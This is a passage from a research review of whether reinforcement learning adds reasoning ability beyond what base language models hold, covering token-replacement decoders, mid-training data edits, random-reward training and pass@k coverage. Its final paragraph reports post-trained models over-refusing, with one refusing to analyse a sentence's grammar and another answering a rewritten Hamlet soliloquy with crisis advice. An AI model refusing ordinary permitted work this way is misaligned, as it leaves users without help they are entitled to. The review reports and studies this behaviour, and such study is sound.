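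Meng and colleagues also found that the RL-trained models' first choice was usually among the base model's top three, even where the distributions differed clearly. The base model still might not have found the same solution easily, because having the right token on a short list at every step is a much weaker condition than choosing it. Choosing among the top five tokens at 38 positions allows 5³⁸ combinations, or about 4 × 10²⁶, although many of them may lead to a correct answer.

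### A recovery that could not have failed

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding on MATH-500 and replaced the base model's token with the RL-trained model's wherever the two disagreed. They replaced tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions, and in all four pairs of models they tested, the corrected base model reached exactly the same accuracy as the RL-trained one. They concluded that these few token choices account for the entire gain from RL.

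The match is guaranteed by the way the decoder works. At the first step, there are two cases:

- If both models have the same first choice, the decoder writes it, and it is also the RL-trained model's first choice.
- If their first choices differ, the decoder writes the RL-trained model's.

Either way, the text starts with the token that the RL-trained model would produce under greedy decoding. Both models are then given this text, and the same is true of every later token, so the final output is the RL-trained model's own greedy answer, word for word. The same procedure would give a perfect "recovery" for any two models with the same vocabulary, even if the base model had learned nothing, though it would need more replacements.

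The two outputs may occasionally differ, because the procedure, as described, replaces a token only if the RL-trained model's choice is among the base model's top five. The paper's text reports no disagreements outside the top five, but its table gives them as 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. If the decoder left those tokens unchanged, this would affect at most about one token in 800.

Zhang and colleagues' 90.5% has no such guarantee, because their decoder samples from the base model wherever the two models' first choices agree. The sampled token can differ from that shared first choice and change the text that follows.

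Akgül and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they replaced the base model's token at each disagreement with a random one from its top 20. This did no better than the base model alone, and often did worse. A random token from the top 20 will often be a poor one, though, so this comparison is easy to beat. Zhang and colleagues used a fairer control, the base model's own most likely token.

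In the second test, the decoder used the RL-trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was high and the base model's token everywhere else, whether or not the two models disagreed. This matched the RL-trained model's accuracy for one pair, came close for a second, and clearly improved on the base model for the other two. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a good guide to where a correction would help.

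### Locating a mistake and correcting it

Zhang and colleagues also found that they could predict where the two models differ, mainly from the base model's confidence. They trained a classifier to find the 10% of positions where the models' distributions differed most, and it ranked one of these above a randomly chosen other position 97% to 98% of the time. But finding these positions doesn't identify the right token to use there, and the decoders that come close to the RL-trained model's score all get their tokens from another network.

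Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, show how misleading a high recovery rate from such a decoder can be. Their base model, Qwen3-0.6B, received tokens from the post-trained Qwen3-8B, which has over ten times as many weights. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 13.0% | 36.0% |
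| With about 4% of tokens from the 8B model | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| With about 13% of tokens from the 8B model | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, post-trained | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 78.1% | 87.3% |

With 13% of its tokens from the larger 8B model, the small base model recovered 157% of the pass@8 gap to its own post-trained version. The additional ability came from the 8B model, so this result does not show that the small base model already had more ability than post-training brought out. Recovery also depends on the metric. With 4% of tokens replaced, it is 91% on pass@8 but only 53% on pass@1.

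The experiment shows that the position of the replacements matters. Replacing 4% of tokens at the points of greatest disagreement gave a pass@1 of 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for replacing a random 25% and 25.7% for replacing an initial stretch of about that size. Shen and colleagues found that words that plan the next step made up a third of the tokens replaced at the points of greatest disagreement, but only 1.9% of the base model's text.

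These experiments differ from the fixed opening in how much information the decoder adds. The opening's two tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, take about 33 bits to specify, and the same two are used for every problem. Zhang and colleagues' decoder makes about 250 corrections in a response of some 6,200 tokens. Specifying their positions takes around 1,500 bits, and choosing one of four alternatives at each takes another 500, for a total of roughly 2,000 bits per response. The right corrections also depend on what the response has derived so far.

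The result with Olmo's opening is therefore good evidence that the base weights could already solve most of MATH-500, and that ordinary sampling often failed to start the solution. The 90.5% on AIME shows that the RL gain is concentrated in a small share of tokens, but not whether the base model could have chosen those tokens without help.

Akgül and colleagues tested whether a base model can learn these choices from its own attempts. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples 20 answers to each of 150 problems and keeps 50 problems that the base model solves only some of the time. Training then makes tokens from correct answers more likely and tokens from incorrect answers less likely at high-entropy positions, while keeping the model close to the base distribution elsewhere. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 70.6%, while two publicly released RL-trained versions scored 65.6%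 and 73.2%.

Training with ReasonMaxxer cost about $5, compared with an estimated $600 and $6,300 for the two RL-trained versions. ReasonMaxxer changes the weights through a small add-on with less than 1% as many parameters as the model, so its gain does not count as decoding. But it never uses another model's tokens. Apart from the problems and some tuning on held-out examples, the only outside information it uses is whether each of the base model's 3,000 answers was right.

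## Are today's base models already trained to assist?

Olmo-3-7B's base weights solved most of MATH-500 when each response started with two fixed tokens. But AI2 had trained those weights on worked reasoning and assistant conversations before releasing them. If an ability came from such text, a decoder that elicits it is bringing out earlier assistant training, and the result shows little about what a network learns from ordinary books and web pages.

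### Assistant text in pretraining

Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called mid-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller, selected set of texts with more mathematics, code and questions. Other language models write much of this material. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a common method in which developers prompt a stronger model to produce the texts directly.

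*Olmo 3* (2025), AI2's report on its model, gives the full recipe. After pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens, AI2 trained the model on another 100 billion:

| Kind of text | Share of mid-training tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% |
| Instructions and responses | 6.1% |

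Post-trained models such as QwQ, Gemini and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the reasoning traces, which are long solutions with plans, checks and corrections. The mathematics data includes 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. MATH-500 comes from the same collection, so Olmo had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar problems, although AI2 removed texts that matched benchmark questions.

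The instruction data includes 1.45 million documents from a set made for tuning assistants, whereas LIMA had only 1,000 examples. AI2 joined the messages in these conversations with blank lines instead of turn markers. The opening that Wang and colleagues selected for Olmo also includes a blank line, and that opening works almost as well without "Okay" (76.6%) as with it (76.9%). The model may have learned from the conversations that replies follow a blank line, but the researchers did not test this.

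AI2 said it included instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. Its researchers judged candidate data mixes partly by instruction-tuning the models trained on them and testing the results.

Assistant text also influenced the main part of pretraining. AI2 picked out high-quality web pages with a classifier that had learned from chatbot conversations, among other examples of quality. The highest-scoring pages could appear up to seven times in the training data.

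Other developers do similar things. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training on 1.15 trillion tokens, mostly reasoning data, about half of which is synthetic. Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen2. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), developers report both benefits and limitations of using such data at this stage, so it is unclear how much it helps.

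### Making "chicken" a reasoning word

"Okay" opens 83% of the reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. To find out whether this is why the word works, Wang and colleagues edited the data and repeated part of the training. They started from the last checkpoint before mid-training and used a 10-billion-token version of AI2's mix, keeping the texts in the same order. In one run, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers.

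The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when the response begins with a full stop, a blank line and the given word:

| First word | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Question:" also replaced by "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed opening | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

The replacement made "Chicken" almost as effective as "Okay". One problem was to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10. Starting with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data invented a problem about boxes of chicken nuggets and answered 18. The model trained on the edited data wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved it. This model still described a chicken as a bird in other contexts. With the full 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" scored 76.9% after the edit and 18.2% without it.

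After the edit removed "Okay" from mid-training, the probability that the model would choose the word after the blank line fell from 15% to about one in two million. But when the researchers supplied "Okay", the model still reasoned as before. Wang and colleagues point out that the word already improved accuracy at the end of the main pretraining stage, when the model typically continued it with "so I'm not sure". Mid-training then increased the advantage.

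"Hmm" is also hard to explain by simple association, since it opens only 13 of 148,607 traces but works about as well as "Okay". The model had probably learned from earlier text that people use both words when they start to think a question over, and applied what it learned from the traces to both.

Mid-training can still override such an effect. After mid-training on data in which "Okay" introduced short questions, the model responded to "Okay" by writing and answering an unrelated question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

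All three versions of the data contained the same reasoning traces except for the edited words, so the experiment shows how a word comes to trigger reasoning, but not whether the traces taught the model to reason.

A replication with Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B gives some idea of how much the traces contribute. They make up only 0.55% of the last stage of its pretraining. Changing about 1,500 occurrences of "Okay" in them raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%, while "Okay" stayed at 19%. Increasing the traces' share to 10%, with their text unedited, raised accuracy with "Okay" from 19.3% to 25.1%, a modest gain for 18 times as many traces. But at least half of the responses with a fixed opening reached the 3,072-token limit, which may hide a larger gain.

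Wang and colleagues also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in Olmo's mid-training data. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%. With "Think step by step", it rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, although that phrase no longer appeared in the mid-training data. An instruction to reason can therefore work because of the texts it appears in, whatever its words mean. Small differences between versions are hard to interpret, because the "chicken" edit also raised accuracy without any fixed opening, and the researchers could not establish why.

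They also compared the network's internal states during MATH-500 responses with its states on about 12,700 training documents. Even without a fixed opening, 66% of the closest matches came from reasoning traces and less than 2% from the main pretraining data. This does not prove that the traces taught the model to reason, because the pretraining documents covered many subjects and few of them would resemble a mathematical solution.

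### Gains from random rewards

Researchers can also look for hidden abilities by training a model with random rewards. If a coin toss decides each answer's score in GRPO training, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded, so the scores carry no information about how to solve the problems.

Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

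One explanation is that the model had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo 2. Much of the evidence on decoding also comes from Qwen models on MATH-500. Because a model assigns high probability to solutions it has memorised, some of power sampling's high recovery rate with Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be recall.

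Training with random rewards may also have a similar effect to changing a decoder setting. GRPO clips its updates, limiting how far each one can change a token's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, and compares it to methods that deliberately reduce entropy. Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy, and it gave the same model a similar gain in Karan and Du's tests. The base model's starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat format made the base model much less accurate, so part of the gain from training could come from adapting to a format.

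Memorised benchmarks cannot explain all the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found similar ones on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B for 500 steps with either correct or random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage solved 2.5% of the problems before this training. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model solved 13.5% at the start, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight random-reward runs from that checkpoint ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

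Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards varied erratically, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 at only three. AI2 itself found no gains when it tested Olmo 3 with random rewards. Also, only the details of the arithmetic problems were new to OLMo 2, because its mid-training included synthetic mathematics designed to improve scores on GSM8K, which has the same kind of problem.

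Mid-training changed how the weights responded to training, as well as the answers the model produced. Mao and colleagues trained the checkpoints from just before and just after the start of mid-training on the same stored answers with the same random scores. When the later checkpoint had generated the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier one gained 2.9.

They then replaced the training problems with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model had no problems to practise on, so it more likely got better at using skills it already had. Mao and colleagues suggest that random-reward training may simply teach a better decoding strategy.

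### Refusals in older and newer base models

Base models also refuse some harmful requests, though many people assume models learn to refuse only in post-training. With greedy decoding, three base models refused an average of 48% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their tuned versions.

Two of them, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, were released after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's. LLaMA-7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, including some claims not to understand the request. The internal signals behind refusals were also less similar between LLaMA and its tuned version than between the newer models and theirs.

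The newer models may have learned their phrasing from chatbot replies on the web or from synthetic data. LLaMA's refusals must have another source, such as people declining requests in writing. The prompts also labelled the reply as an assistant's, which makes a refusal a plausible continuation. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data, which may have made refusals more likely even without any chatbot text. Three models of very different sizes are too few to separate the effect of age from that of size.

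### What ordinary text can supply

Hewitt and colleagues trained OLMo-7B as well as Llama-2-7B because OLMo's developers, unlike Llama's, had said that they had not intentionally added instruction data to pretraining. Both models gave similar results. Replacing the user and assistant tags with the labels "A" and "B" did not change the conclusions, so the models did not depend on recognising those words from chats. OLMo's training data may still have contained conversations that people had posted online.

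LIMA's success also suggests that ordinary text teaches a large model much of what it needs to match requests with suitable answers, since LIMA's starting model was a LLaMA from before ChatGPT.

Models trained only on old text could test this more strictly. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a base model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The model knows about the United Nations, so its training data must include some later text. The researchers first tuned it on requests and answers taken from sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it further with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, and the judge's average rating of its instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

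Errors in scanned books make learning much less efficient, so the low initial rating may not be due to the age of the text alone. The final rating doesn't isolate the effect of old text either, because the judge is a modern assistant. An earlier version with 7 billion weights answered in lists after this stage. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also reports reasonable language understanding from 54 billion tokens of pre-1913 text, but that model was instruction-tuned too.

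Levine and colleagues did not evaluate their untuned model as an assistant, but they trained a second model on modern web text with the same architecture and amount of computation. Running both with Hewitt and colleagues' three rules would show how much training on modern web text contributes to the rules' success.

The evidence for ordinary text is weaker when it comes to reasoning. OLMo 2's main pretraining data came mostly from the web, and after that stage the model solved only 2.5% of Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems with greedy decoding. Training with correct rewards then raised its score to between 61.5% and 90.5%, but barely improved a checkpoint from early in pretraining. Ordinary text had prepared the model to learn arithmetic quickly, but Mao and colleagues did not test whether a different decoder or opening could have reached those scores without training. The large gains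 from opening with "Okay" were in a model that had already been trained to imitate the reasoning of post-trained models.

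## What does post-training add that decoding has not recovered?

Decoders and fixed openings have reproduced much of the gains from reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks, but a gap often remains on harder problems. Post-training might close this gap by giving the model solutions it did not have before. It might instead make the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, for example by raising its success rate from 1 in 100 attempts to 80 in 100, or let it produce in one answer what otherwise takes many samples.

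### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL adds reliability but no new solutions. They sampled up to hundreds of answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. They reasoned that if RL taught a model to solve new problems, the RL-trained model should keep its lead over the base model however many attempts both get.

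One study compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with their RL-trained versions on mathematics problems. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for a single attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Almost all the AIME 2024 problems that an RL-trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve.

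Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model would have written the RL-trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity on 16 answers from each model. The RL-trained model's answers were among those with the lowest perplexity.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, even apart from the small number of problems. Perplexity averages over all tokens, and the gain from RL can depend on a few of them. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model's probability for 40 of them falls from 50% to 10%. Perplexity rises by less than 7%, but the solution becomes about 10²⁸ times less probable.

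### What a few hundred attempts cannot show

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 92% for p = 1%, 23% for p = 0.1% and 2.5% for p = 0.01%. When all 256 attempts fail, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1.2%, so the model may still be able to produce the solution, but rarely.

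More attempts lower this limit but never bring it to zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. For a 100-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that would take about 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. Their argument therefore relies on the base models succeeding within a realistic number of attempts (128 or 1,024).

The decoder also affects which problems appear unsolvable. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If top-p removes a token that a solution needs, this decoder cannot produce that solution in any number of attempts, even though the weights give it some probability. A problem that looks unsolvable under these settings may be solvable under pure sampling.

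Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Base models may benefit more from luck because their answers vary more. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per AIME problem and found an average of 9.4 different final answers from Qwen3-4B's base model and 8.0 from its RL-trained version.

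Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest correct answers. On GSM8K problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME problems, the base model had at least one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the RL-trained model for four of six. This suggests that most of these successes were not guesses, but the sample is small.

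Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in programming, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The programming results followed the same pattern. However, the starting models had already gone through instruction tuning or training on another model's reasoning, so these results are weaker evidence about base models.

### When training reaches further

The way GRPO learns helps to explain why it often fails to widen a model's coverage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from the quantity that tells GRPO how strongly to reinforce each answer:

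advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ (group's standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. The same model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO therefore learns mostly from problems that the model already solves fairly often.

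Cai and colleagues tried to give the model something to learn from on harder problems. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the current model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it failed to solve in 256. A teacher model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, and the researchers briefly fine-tuned the current model on those solutions before training it with GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

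This gain cannot be attributed to RL alone, because the teacher supplied up to 60 solutions. At least three of the five starting models had also already been post-trained. Failure in 256 attempts does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, so the teacher's examples may have made the models' own rare solutions more common instead of teaching new mathematics.

Training on many solutions from a stronger model puts information from another network into the weights, and its effect is clearer. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The trained version scored well above the base model at every number of attempts they tested.

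Longer training may also take a model beyond its base model. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually overtake the base model. When they increased the number of answers per training problem from 8 to 32, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and others, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL can widen coverage. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) cites the same study and adds that the effect depends on the starting model and the length of training.

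RL might also combine skills that the base model has but rarely uses together, as Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025. Suppose a problem requires two steps, and the base model takes each of them 1% of the time. It takes both in only one of every 10,000 attempts, so the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 2.5%. RL on easier problems that need only one of the steps could raise the rate for each step to 80%, and the rate for both together to 64%.

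### What reliability is worth

Zhang and colleagues repeated the large-sample comparison on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B. They included their two-model decoder, which uses the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differ.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model | Two-model decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
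| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

Up to 16 attempts, the base model needs about four times as many attempts as the RL-trained model to reach a similar score. At 256 attempts, the RL-trained model no longer has an advantage. The base model's score is still rising by about nine points each time the number of attempts doubles, so it can solve more problems than it does in 256 attempts.

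The two-model decoder solved more problems than the RL-trained model, leading by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its 5.9-point lead over the base model is less certain because the interval (−0.3 to 10.7) includes zero. Combining the models within a response helped more than choosing one at random for each whole response, which scored only 61.45% with the RL-trained model chosen 92% of the time.

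The result shows that the RL-trained model's token choices can help solve problems that the model does not solve by itself. Zhang and colleagues say this does not prove that RL creates solutions unavailable to the base model. The decoder mixes two models, and a limited number of attempts cannot reveal every solution that either could produce.

High coverage also helps a user only if someone can recognise the right answer. In the main run, with 16 attempts per problem, the base model produced a correct answer to 36 of the 120 problems, but majority voting chose it for only 20, a score of 16.7%. A single answer scored 10.0% from the base model and 19.3% from the RL-trained model, so voting recovered about 72% of the gain from RL, using 16 times as many answers. With voting, the RL-trained model scored 25.8%.

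Voting and power sampling favour answers that are already likely under the base model. If a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. GRPO can reverse this order because a checker rewards the right answer and not the wrong one during training. Many such corrections can also improve the model's answers to problems without a checker. A decoder that uses only the base model's probabilities has no comparable information about which answers are correct.

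Current RL leaves much of the base model's coverage unused. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms and tested it on 821 competition problems. With every algorithm, the trained model's pass@1 was still about 43 to 44 points below the base model's pass@256. Some of that gap may come from lucky guesses, which no training could turn into reliable solutions.

### Writing a search into the weights

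A decoder that searches for a good answer has to repeat the search for every question. Training can do the searching in advance and adjust the weights so that the model writes a similar answer directly. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, did this with the parallel power sampler of Azizi and colleagues:

1. The model in training writes 16 candidate answers at a temperature of 0.25, in blocks of 64 tokens.
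2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each block. When the candidates' weights become too uneven, the sampler replaces those it rates poorly with copies of those it rates well.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write the finished candidates, with the largest increases for those that the power distribution favours most.

Training ran for 300 steps with two GSM8K questions each. It used no reference answers and no stronger model. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 problems from MATH-500:

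| Weights | One answer | Sampler with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| After training | 78.4% | 80.0% |

The trained model kept 94% of the sampler's gain with one answer per question. That result used a temperature of 0.25, so the model still relied on a suitable decoder setting. On a slightly different set of 200 problems, it scored 73.3% at a temperature of 1 and 78.5% at 0.25.

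The table gives a measured example of the earlier warning about adding up shares. The sampler and the training together raise the score by 13.2 points. Decoding accounts for 94% of this gain if the sampler comes first, but only 12% if the training comes first. Either one alone produces most of the gain, so a decoder might also have produced a gain found in the weights.

In practice, training does the search once, before the model is used, while the sampler repeats it for every new question. Training generated 9,600 answers in total, and the sampler generates 15 extra answers per question, so the sampler reaches the same total after 640 questions. It takes more than 640 questions for training to use less compute overall, because training also has to score the answers and update the weights.

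A comparison with GRPO suggests that short RL runs may do little more than this kind of sharpening. When both methods started from Qwen3-8B-Base and generated the same number of answers, the new method scored 3.75 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500, a difference of less than two standard errors. In 39% of the groups in GRPO's run, every answer received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups. Both runs were small compared with published RL training runs.

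Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also describe the two methods as complementary. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.25% to 64.00% on MATH-500, and adding their method raised it to 73.25%. But their method reached the same score without GRPO. The combination did better than either method alone only on AIME, at 12.92% compared with 10.83%, a small difference on 60 problems.

Some models gain more from sharpening than others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improves even when trained with random rewards, gained 23 points at a temperature of 1, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about three. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL had already been trained with RL, and lowering its temperature did not help, but this method still raised its score from 47.1% to 51.5%.

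### Abilities that decoding has not yet recovered

The largest recent gap between base and post-trained models comes from *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), a test of linguistic and literary analysis. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote its 236 questions and their ideal answers. In one question, a speaker says there is a lot of backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man". A complete answer must explain that "drop" could mean either sharing the backstory or leaving it out.

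Human assessors gave Ministral 3 14B's base model 2.5% of the available points and its instruction-tuned version 34.9%. DeepSeek V3's base model scored 2.7% and its post-trained version 40.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest in the test, at 72.3%.

Foster and colleagues tested up to ten wordings of each question. An AI judge scored the two base models' answers to these versions at 7.5% and 7.9%. But the researchers did not put worked examples in the prompt or compare decoders. The base models also had shorter output limits than the post-trained ones, and system instructions varied across models. Ministral's base model left 22 answers blank, but this explains little of the gap, since both base models scored 2.9% on the questions that every model answered.

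The results could therefore mean that the base models lack the skill, or that they rarely attempt the task. Foster and colleagues' wording fits both readings, since they write that post-training makes linguistic knowledge "accessible and usable" and also that it "adds linguistic competencies piecemeal". A very low score under plain conditions doesn't settle the question, because Hewitt and colleagues' three rules raised Llama-2-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval tenfold without any training. Running the base models on the LALA questions with such rules, and with a few worked examples, would show how much of the gap remains.

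Allen-Zhu looked for skills that pretraining had failed to provide. He trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, most on a trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. In one test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people, then links each of three new people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model has to answer when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

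Almost every model stayed within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-weight Transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When the text stated the person's birth year directly, so that finding it took a single step, the Transformers succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, even with the unrelated text. Models with linear attention, which needs less computation than the usual mechanism, often failed at this simpler task too.

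Allen-Zhu concludes that a base model should already have such basic skills, because adding them in a short post-training stage is difficult. He did not post-train these 64 networks and bases this conclusion on his earlier controlled experiments. In one, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions did not learn to correct mistakes. Fine-tuning a small number of added weights did not teach it to do so, and fine-tuning the whole network worked only if the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. Allen-Zhu calls adding a missing skill this late difficult, "though not impossible".

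This fits Mao and colleagues' finding that RL greatly improved OLMo 2's arithmetic when applied after the main pretraining stage but hardly helped when applied to an early checkpoint. Models that score low before RL can therefore differ greatly in how well pretraining has prepared them to benefit from it.

It is also unclear how much of the two-hop failure comes from the form of the answer. Someone solving the problem could first write down whose birth year matches, then look up that year. Allen-Zhu's earlier work found that models struggled to compare or classify facts stored in their weights unless they wrote the facts down first. He reports that other question wordings and answer formats did not help on the two-hop test, but he gives no separate results for a prompt or opening that makes the model write out the intermediate step.

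### What post-training takes away

Training towards one good answer can make a model less varied. In 16 responses to the same AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters) from the base model, 3.2 from the RL-trained model, and 9.7 from their two-model decoder.

Changing the temperature does not restore the coverage lost in post-training, meaning the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Yue and colleagues raised an RL-trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The model then solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8, and neither improved on the coverage at 0.6. The loss of coverage therefore seems to come largely from the weights.

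RL developers sometimes add a penalty for moving away from the original model's distribution, but this standard safeguard did not help either. When Yue and colleagues added the penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was well below what it was without it.

Instruction tuning can also weaken few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Reducing the strength of the tuning afterward improves few-shot performance on classic language tasks across several model families, but lowers AlpacaEval scores. Foster and colleagues point to another possible loss, since instruction tuning can lower scores on a benchmark that checks whether a model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones.

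Post-trained models also have their own ways of being unhelpful. On the LALA questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to analyse the grammar of a sentence containing the phrase "in sexless marriages". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol treated a rewritten soliloquy from *Hamlet* as a possible sign of suicidal intent and responded with crisis advice.
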